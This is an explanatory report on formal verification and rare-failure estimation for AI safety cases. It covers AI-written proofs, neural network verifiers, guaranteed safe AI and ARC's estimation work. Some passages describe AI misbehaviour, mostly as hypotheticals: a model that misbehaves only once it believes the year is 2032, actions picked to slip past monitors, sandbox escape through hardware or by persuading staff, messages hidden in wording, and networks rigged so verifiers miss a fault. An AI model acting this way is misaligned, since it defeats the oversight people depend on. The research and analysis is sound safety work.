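In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in a few weeks. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random or altered data to a library and report crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) calls this "turning tests into proofs". The fuzz test already defines what should happen, and Claude proved that it happens for every input, not only for those tested.

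EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The property to be proved is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux. The libraries may still have bugs in other functions, or in the same functions when the input is larger.

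The proofs are about compiled RISC-V machine code, so they do not cover the same library compiled for another processor, and most phones and servers don't use RISC-V. A program can also satisfy the property and still be useless. For example, a decompression library that always returned an empty file would never crash. According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), Claude also proved a stronger claim about the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, that it conforms to the published standard for the format.

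Some of the most useful results were failed proofs, because they exposed errors in the code. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proof for a repaired library applies only to the repaired code, so anyone relying on that proof has to install the repair.

Two other projects have verified code for more common processors. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the 64-bit ARM machine code for the library behind the Signal messaging app. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the family of processors in most servers. Leip explains that verifying the machine code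 removes the need to trust a compiler and allows the same method to work for programs in any language.

### What AI has done to the cost

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's first proof. OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 instructions typically needs 600,000 lines. Comparing line counts somewhat overstates the newer project's achievement, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel behaves correctly, which is much harder than showing that a program doesn't crash.

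Other companies report large time savings on more comparable tasks. In July 2025 Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction its software accepts can pay its fees. The company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* says AI agents could probably now do more than 95 percent of that proof. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports translating verified material from Rocq to Lean 350 times as fast as people could have.

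Language models suit this work because, as Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if they make up nonsense. The checker will reject an invalid proof, and the model can try again. By contrast, errors in human mathematicians' published proofs can remain in print for decades.

The checker cannot catch a bad specification, however, and a prover allowed to edit the specification could make its task trivial. In the system built by Chaudhuri and colleagues, an agent writes the specification under human guidance, and the agents that write proofs cannot change it. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which consist of the specifications and a formal description of ARM machine code. That is only 0.4 percent of the total, but three times the length of seL4's C code. Reviewing those lines still depends on human judgment, and nobody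 has measured how many mistakes the reviewers miss.

### Proving a property of a small neural network

A verified kernel and compiler can ensure that a computer carries out a neural network's arithmetic as written, but ensuring that the result is a good answer requires proving a property of the network itself.

Many networks consist of layers of simple units called ReLUs. Each one adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if not. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs. The first outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and the network's answer is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the answer never exceeds 1.5. A solver could proceed as follows:

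1. It looks for a counterexample, an x between −1 and 1 for which the answer is above 1.5.
2. It calculates the range of each unit. Both can output anything from 0 to 1, so as far as these ranges show, the answer might be as high as 2.
3. Since that is too high, it splits the problem according to whether the first unit is on. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the answer is x, which is at most 1. If x is 0 or negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the answer is −x, again at most 1.
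4. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x.

Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can quickly find a solution or show that none exists. But the number of on/off combinations can double with every unit.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues used this approach on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks replaced a table of more than two gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs, takes measurements such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units would be impossible, so the solver, Reluplex, splits into cases only when it has to. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear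 of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. It also showed that a network violated another property. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of a weak left turn, the network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or another weak left, but after eleven hours Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else.

Sampling like RoMA's could have estimated how often such an error occurs, but could not have shown that the first property always holds. Even so, the proof does not show that two aircraft won't collide, because it assumes accurate sensors and does not cover whether the aircraft can turn in time.

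### Why larger networks are hard to verify

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, such as "A or B or C is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network can test this condition by calculating 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all the conditions. Additional units ensure that each variable is exactly 0 or 1, so with a hundred conditions, the output reaches 100 only if all of them hold. A fast way of checking whether the output always stays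 below 100 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

This result concerns the hardest networks, and real ones may be easier to verify. Newer tools use tighter bounds, so they need to split less. In the example, the first unit's output is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, which proves the property without splitting, whereas the separate ranges allowed 2. A tool can pass such linear bounds through a network layer by layer, which mostly takes matrix arithmetic that graphics processors do well. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and splits only the cases these bounds don't settle. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* also lists ERAN, from ETH Zurich, and Marabou 2.0, a descendant of Reluplex.

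Since 2022, the annual competition for neural network verification tools has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The best tools have solved some of its problems because these concern only small changes to particular images. Such changes cannot switch most of the network's units on or off, so the tools have few cases to check. A proof that a classifier withstands small changes to a thousand photographs does not establish how it will classify another photograph.

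Language models are harder to verify, partly because they are far bigger. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small one, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Language models also multiply the outputs of units together, which loosens the bounds. Nobody has written a specification for most of the behavior that worries people, such as deceiving a user. Researchers sometimes seek mathematical results about these models' average behavior instead of worst-case guarantees.

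### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually treat their weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has too few binary digits to store 16,777,217. If a network then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0 instead of 1.

Dániel Zombori and colleagues used this effect in 2021 to hide a fault in a network. In exact arithmetic, one unit always has the same value, so the verifier, which did not model the rounding correctly, certified the network as robust. When the network runs on a computer, a particular pattern in the image changes the unit's value, and the network gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Tiny random changes to the weights would remove the fault.

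The same year, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that networks nobody has tampered with are also vulnerable. They searched near the limits of what a verifier had certified and found images that the network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled this out. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that results that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". That goes too far for a network whose correct answer outscores the others by a wide margin, since the rounding errors in an ordinary network are small, but an engineer who relies on the margin has to prove that it is bigger than the error.

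In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed that a proof about a neural network may not hold for the deployed network, even if the verifier allows for its own rounding by always rounding its bounds outward. The result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and can change from one run to the next. They built networks that behave well in one setting and badly in another, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the bad behavior. A safety case that uses such a proof therefore has to specify the hardware and software on which the network will run, much as Anthropic's proofs specify RISC-V and a memory limit.

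### Guaranteed safe AI

Since proving much about a large model looks impractical, some researchers would leave the model unverified and check the actions it proposes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model predicts the effects of each action, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the action satisfies the specification according to the world model. The AI system can act only through this "gatekeeper".

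Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical store, and the specification requires the chance of overheating on any day to be at most 1 in 10,000. The world model might assume that each of two pumps has at most a 1 in 200 chance of failing on any day, that they fail independently, and that the outside temperature is between −10 and 40 degrees. The verifier shows that one pump is enough at every temperature in that range, so overheating requires both pumps to fail. The chance of that is at most 1 in 40,000 per day, so the verifier approves the plan.

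The proof is deductive, but its conclusion is a probability. It covers every temperature in the range, so it needs no weather forecast. If the temperature reaches 45 degrees, or if both pumps depend on one power cable, the bound may be wrong by any amount.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale that starts at level 0, where the verifier gives no quantitative guarantee. At levels 6 and 7, it calculates an estimate that would reach a correct bound if the computer ran long enough, but nobody can be sure the estimate is correct when the calculation stops. At levels 8 and 9, it proves an upper bound on the probability of harm. The approach therefore already includes some probabilistic verification, and a developer who adopts it has to say which level the evidence reaches.

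### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had not proved that the rover would land, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

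Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research program on this approach, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but says the model needs to be sound, not complete. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. When engineers are unsure of a quantity, they can leave it open and prove that the system is safe whatever its value. They therefore don't need the complete data about starting conditions that Dickson thinks would be impossible to collect.

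This answers the demand for precision, but engineers can find out whether a model is sound only by observing the world. Someone needs good reason to believe that the pumps are independent and that 40 degrees is the limit. Adding more possibilities to be safe also makes approval harder, and if the model allows for everything, the verifier can't approve anything.

All sides discuss DNA synthesis as an example. Dickson argues that proving a virus harmless would require simulating several years in the life of a human body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds says such proofs would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

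Ammann proposes a narrower test. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but those errors are on the safe side. She concedes that the full scheme is too hard at present. The test would also miss DNA that does harm in some other way, such as the sequence Dickson mentioned earlier, which someone inserts directly into human cells.

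Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark proposed provably safe DNA machines in 2023, says in a comment on Ammann's post that they never meant to predict which sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That is a claim about software and hardware, much closer to what engineers have already verified. The proof's usefulness depends on the board's judgment and on how much legitimate research the list leaves out.

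Human behavior is a harder case than DNA. One commenter asked Ammann how anybody could produce a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system will not exploit it. Another suggested limiting how much information the system can send. Ammann's post describes a way to do that, although it requires a task with exactly one correct solution, and few tasks have one. If the system has to prove that its solution is correct and that no other exists, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of wording. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. She has in mind electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with good scientific models.

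The two sides therefore agree on chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates limit the method to closed, well-understood areas when discussing its feasibility, but cite the dangers of general AI when arguing for its importance.

### Specifications, monitors and the software around a model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for randomized testing, has a broader objection. He argues that a developer who presents a world model and a proof has only moved the problem "around a bit", because people now have to be convinced that the model is accurate. He would rather the developer directly examined what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with this one they are at least written down where others can examine them. Writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true, but it is an advantage for a safety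 case, because a reviewer can more easily dispute a claim that two pumps are independent than a claim that an AI model has good character.

She also suggests ways to make specifications easier. In one, a powerful AI system runs a plant while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that, for the next step or two, the trusted controller could still take over and bring the plant back to safety, rather than that everything the AI system might do is safe. A monitor compares measurements with the world model's predictions and switches to the trusted controller if they diverge.

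Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors, but says they would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. In the chemical store, a thermometer that triggers a shutdown at 39 degrees protects against the failure of the assumption on which the proof depends. A monitor helps only if the problem shows up in its measurements and leaves enough time to act, and an AI system trying to cause harm would look for actions that meet neither condition.

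Dickson also doubts that anyone could know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Chatbot users, for example, can't inspect the computer that runs the chatbot. Ammann proposes to address this by cryptographically tying the proof to the system and running the system on tamper-resistant hardware, but then that hardware must be trusted too.

Omohundro's more general reply is that people should design new systems that can be verified rather than try to verify existing ones. He agrees that proving properties of large language models is impractical. Instead, an untrusted model would have to supply a proof with each solution, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such systems could compete with more general ones, and notes that a few lines of code can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out. Another commenter asked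 what share of valuable work consists of tasks for which anybody could write the specification, but got no figure in reply.

The proofs of 2026 support one prediction from each side. Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs but not with building models and specifications. Omohundro, in early 2025, expected powerful and widely available AI theorem provers soon. Those provers arrived, and their main engineering successes have been in software, where people can write down exactly what each instruction does. No comparable result exists for a chemical plant or a virus. Proofs can still protect people from an AI model indirectly, by securing the software that confines it. If a model can leave its sandbox only through an operating system, a verified kernel removes many of the ways out, whatever the model's goals. It does not prevent escapes that exploit the hardware or rely on persuading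 an employee.

### The Safeguarded AI program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the best-known attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, the Safeguarded AI program, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The program aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only through gatekeepers.

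ARIA was about to choose a team to train AI models for this kind of work, but it has since stopped the selection. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. He also said general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon be able to do much of the work anyway. In the program's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that the agency moved the £18 million set aside for this training to tools for modeling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient.

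The tools are meant to let large groups of AI agents build models and proofs while people review the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects most of the remaining trust to rest on these. One line of work concerns neural controllers, for example in a power grid. An AI system would look for a "certificate" that a controller keeps the grid stable, rather than proving it directly. The certificate could be a formula that assigns a number to every state of the grid, with the number always falling as the grid returns to normal. Like a certificate of primality, it may be hard to find but is much easier to check.

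In May 2026 the tooling work was fully funded, and ARIA still had money to allocate for applications. The first application is cybersecurity, where formal verification already has results to build on. The program is due to end in late 2027.

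## Estimating failure rates from a model's internals

Sampling n inputs cannot measure a failure rate much lower than 1/n, and nobody can formally verify a large model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for a standard between sampling and proof. It wants to calculate from a model's weights a best estimate of how often the model fails, without having to prove the estimate correct.

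### Independent until shown otherwise

Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. For example, they can estimate how many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, lie below 100 million. A number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln x)². Summing this probability over every x below 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs.

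But the two events are connected. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x is a prime above 3, it is not a multiple of 3, which lowers the chance that x + 2 also isn't one from 2/3 to 1/2 and multiplies the estimate by 3/4. With similar corrections for 5, 7 and the larger primes, the total factor is about 1.32 and the estimate rises to about 440,400, compared with the true number of 440,312.

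*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. For example, someone who knows the averages of X and Y, but nothing about how they are related, estimates the average of XY as E[X] × E[Y]. If she later notices a connection, she revises the estimate. The earlier argument was a best guess from what she had considered, so the revision does not refute it.

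The same reasoning can also go badly wrong. Applied to x and x + 1, it gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the stated probability leaves out the chance that somebody will notice a connection like this. That probability is therefore not the confidence that a safety case needs.

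They also apply the method to a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does, and each of those gates outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If the two gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47 percent. The true probability is 25 percent because the two gates share an input, as far more do in a neural network, which is a much larger circuit.

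### Failures that no sample contains

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. If three units inside the model each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active, someone who could see this structure could estimate the chance of misbehavior without writing a convincing article from 2032.

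The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a numerical example. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it in a sample would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

The saving depends entirely on independence, just as a company can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if they fail independently. ARC proposes using the model's structure to establish independence instead of assuming it.

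### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a calculation based on structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computing, if someone supplies a suitable explanation of the structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let M be a network with weights θ. It takes a context c and a random input x, and one run takes time T. For each c, let μ(c) be the network's average output over x, and σ²(c) the variance of that output. The principle says that for every kind of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

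1. G runs in time proportional to T/ε², the time that 1/ε² samples would take.
2. Averaged over c, the squared error (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² is at most ε² times the average of σ²(c), which is the error that those samples would give.
3. G is "mechanistic".

With ε = 0.01, for example, G must do as well as 10,000 samples. The context is needed because otherwise π could simply state the network's average output and G could copy it.

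ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. The mechanistic estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, whereas sampling would give 1. If an output of 1 meant a catastrophe, no engineer should accept the mechanistic estimate. ARC thinks that such a run of 1s must have a reason, and that an estimator given the reason would give the correct value. Until somebody finds that reason, the mechanistic estimate can be far worse than sampling, so a developer should always compare the two.

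A method that only matches sampling would not help with rare failures. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the principle with ε = 0.01 allows a typical error about 300 times as large as the probability. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

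### Estimates for small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods for estimating the probability that a language model's top choice for the next token (a word or word fragment) would be a particular rare one. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens of eight types, such as English words or pieces of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4 billion times on each type to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

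Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, that input counts for a thousandth as much. One raised the probability of each helpful token separately, and the other searched for combinations of tokens.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, used the model's internal signals just before its final step. It split the signals from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This produced about 4 billion artificial cases from 65,536 runs, and a sorting trick avoided checking them one by one. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

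Importance sampling, which searches for failing inputs, did best. Quadratic logit decomposition, the method closest to ARC's goal, came second, and a simpler method that fitted a normal curve was barely better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still expect searching to fail in some cases. For example, the hash function SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

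These scores also overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no input that produced them. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't show whether the model cannot fail or the search missed the inputs that make it fail.

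Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many sets of internal signals, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. Its estimates were centered closer to the truth than those of quadratic logit decomposition, which were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But they were also more scattered, and some were far too low. When the researchers penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety case might, the older method scored better. (For a probability of one in a billion, even the "true" value rests on about four observed events.)

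The staged method uses a formula for how common each set of signals is, which treats the signals as independent after a change of coordinates. Some of the sets the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification, and have not tested the method on models as large as today's.

### Wide networks with random weights

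ARC's strongest results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., May 2026) shows how to estimate a simple layered network's average output without running any input through it. The weights are random but known, and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

A single ReLU unit shows why calculating from a network's internals can be faster than sampling. If the unit's input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a whole network, the signals in later layers are not exactly normally distributed. Wu and colleagues therefore track the signals' averages, variances and correlations, and higher-order quantities that measure the departure from a normal distribution. They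 calculate these statistics for each layer from those of the layer before.

For a fixed number of layers, one version of the method provably matches sampling, up to a constant factor, as the layers get wider. When the required error is small enough, a better version needs less computation by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which ReLUs are not, and the bound is an average over random weights, so a particular network could be an exception.

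The experiments did use ReLUs. In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the better version was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, its most detailed setting did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations, but their current program spends most of its time on steps that add little to that count.

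The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold. Its relative error was under 30 percent even when that probability was around one in 570,000, so rare that 5,695 samples would almost certainly include no such output.

Nobody knows whether a calculation of this kind can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is very small. Training is a further problem because it gives the weights structure that the method does not account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights stopped being random.

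### Short proofs of a small model's accuracy

Knowing a trained model's structure can also support a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they can all be checked to find the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

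To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. A model pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies whatever it attended to. The researchers tried 102 ways of turning this description into a proof, including these:

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 percent |
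| Splits the model into three paths and checks each one | 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Also uses the description of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2 percent |
| Uses cruder bounds on the unexplained parts | 2 million | 0.0003 percent |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, but it shows only that the failure rate is at most 4.7 percent, almost 60 times the true rate. Sixty-four random tests with no failures would support the same limit with 95 percent confidence, while the proof establishes it with certainty and without assuming independence.

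Shorter proofs give weaker results because each model contains small irregularities that the description doesn't explain. A proof has to cover the case where they all push toward a wrong answer. If 100 irregularities can each shift a result by 1 in either direction, the worst total is 100, whereas independent shifts would typically add up to about 10. A heuristic argument would use the smaller figure unless someone found a reason for the shifts to go in the same direction. That figure would usually be more accurate, but it wouldn't be guaranteed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of a model, since a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound.

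### Objections and ARC's replies

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but there is no agreed test for a good heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and knew of no estimator that has them all. Even correct arguments can make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without calculating any digits, the best guess is 20 × 4.5, or 90, and the true sum is 78. Someone who revealed only the digits above 4 would push the estimate further above the true sum, although every digit was correct. A developer could mislead an estimator in the same way by choosing which facts about a model to report.

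That paper proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but found that one exact version of this rule is computationally intractable even for a fairly simple problem. Since 2025 ARC has instead judged its methods by whether they match sampling. This standard is easier to test, but only where sampling works, which excludes the rare failures that matter most.

Another objection is that a model's structure may be hidden on purpose. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers, accepts that analyzing a model's weights after training would then be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes to watch training instead and record each piece of structure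 as it forms, and hopes that this will take no more computation than the training itself. The account admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding and using structure, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation, because some true statements about how training selected the weights have no short check. An estimate based on watching training would not be transferable in Easwaran's sense, since a regulator would need access to the training run or good reason to trust the developer's record of it.

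Real inputs raise a different difficulty, since analyzing the weights cannot show how often people ask for medical advice. The 2026 account's solution is to estimate such facts by sampling, because training may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped nature to do so. This is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures. The researcher says ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

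The method also needs a program that decides which outputs count as catastrophic. If the program wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, even a perfect estimate of how often it flags outputs cannot show that real catastrophes are rarer than that. The events in the language-model experiments were single tokens, but a harmful plan may involve thousands of tokens and the use of other software. Hilton acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated the matching sampling principle for realistic transformers, and agrees that handling such behavior sounds "scarily ambitious".

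### What a safety case could cite today

A safety case could cite a compact proof for a very small model with an exact specification and a known distribution of inputs. The proof would support an upper limit on the failure rate for that distribution, and reviewers could check the proof without trusting its author.

For a language model, these estimates are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If importance sampling finds an input that makes the model fail, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on it, just as anyone can check a witness that a number is composite. A high estimate from internal signals is a reason to look for such inputs, but a low estimate does not yet support a claim that failures are rare, because none of these methods has a proven error bound for trained language models. A developer who trains a model to lower its estimate would need other evidence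 that failures are rare, because the training may have exploited the estimator's errors.

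## Combining proofs and tests into one level of confidence

Whoever decides whether to release an AI model has to combine proofs, test results and expert opinion into a single degree of confidence in the safety case's top claim.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

In the simplest calculations, the top claim counts as true if all the claims beneath it are true. If those claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is the product of their separate probabilities (the product rule), so two claims that are each 90 percent likely have an 81 percent chance of both being true.

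The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need independence. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The top claim can be false only if at least one supporting claim is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the separate doubts. For n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ and doubts d₁ to dₙ:

- Product rule: confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- Sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

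If we have 90 percent confidence in each of two claims, we can have at least 80 percent confidence that both are true. Statisticians call this limit the Fréchet lower bound. The bound is exact when no two of the claims can be false together. It is zero when the doubts about the individual claims add up to more than 100 percent.

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims supported it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. The calculation had seven inputs: confidence in the evidence for each of these three claims, and in four "side-claims" that state the conditions for each step of the argument to work.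 With illustrative inputs, the product rule gave about 20 percent confidence and the sum of doubts gave zero.

They then calculated the confidence each input would need for 95 percent confidence overall. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, seven equal doubts can total at most 0.05, so each can be at most 0.05/7, or 0.00714, and each confidence must be at least 99.29 percent. Under the product rule, each confidence must be at least the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27 percent. Both round to 99.3 percent.

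It is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone 99.3 percent sure of detecting every attack of a kind nobody has seen. A complete safety case would also have many more than seven inputs. With 100 inputs, each would need about 99.95 percent confidence for the same overall confidence. If each had 99 percent, the product rule would give 37 percent overall, and the sum of doubts would again give zero.

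Both rules also give more thorough arguments lower confidence, because every additional claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that someone could raise the calculated confidence by deleting a whole branch of the argument along with its evidence. The remaining argument would usually no longer be valid, but the calculation wouldn't account for that.

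Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the inputs from a version of the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts. Their panel would consist of language models, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But different language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

### How the claims support the conclusion

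Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby had proposed both rules as part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases. In December 2025 they stopped recommending them for general use. They explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) that the rules give very low figures and take almost no account of the argument's content. Engineers break a claim into smaller ones for different reasons, and the confidence calculation should depend on that reason.

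Sometimes two kinds of evidence check the same claim in different ways. Suppose testing makes an assessor 95 percent confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes her 90 percent confident. If the two methods fail independently, the probability that both miss a problem is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, so her confidence rises to 99.5 percent. The product rule would instead multiply the two confidences and give 85.5 percent.

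Other claims divide up the possible circumstances without overlapping. If 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 percent from another alone and 10 percent from everything else, and the assessor is 90, 95 and 80 percent confident in the corresponding claims, the assessor's average confidence, weighted by share of risk, is 90.5 percent.

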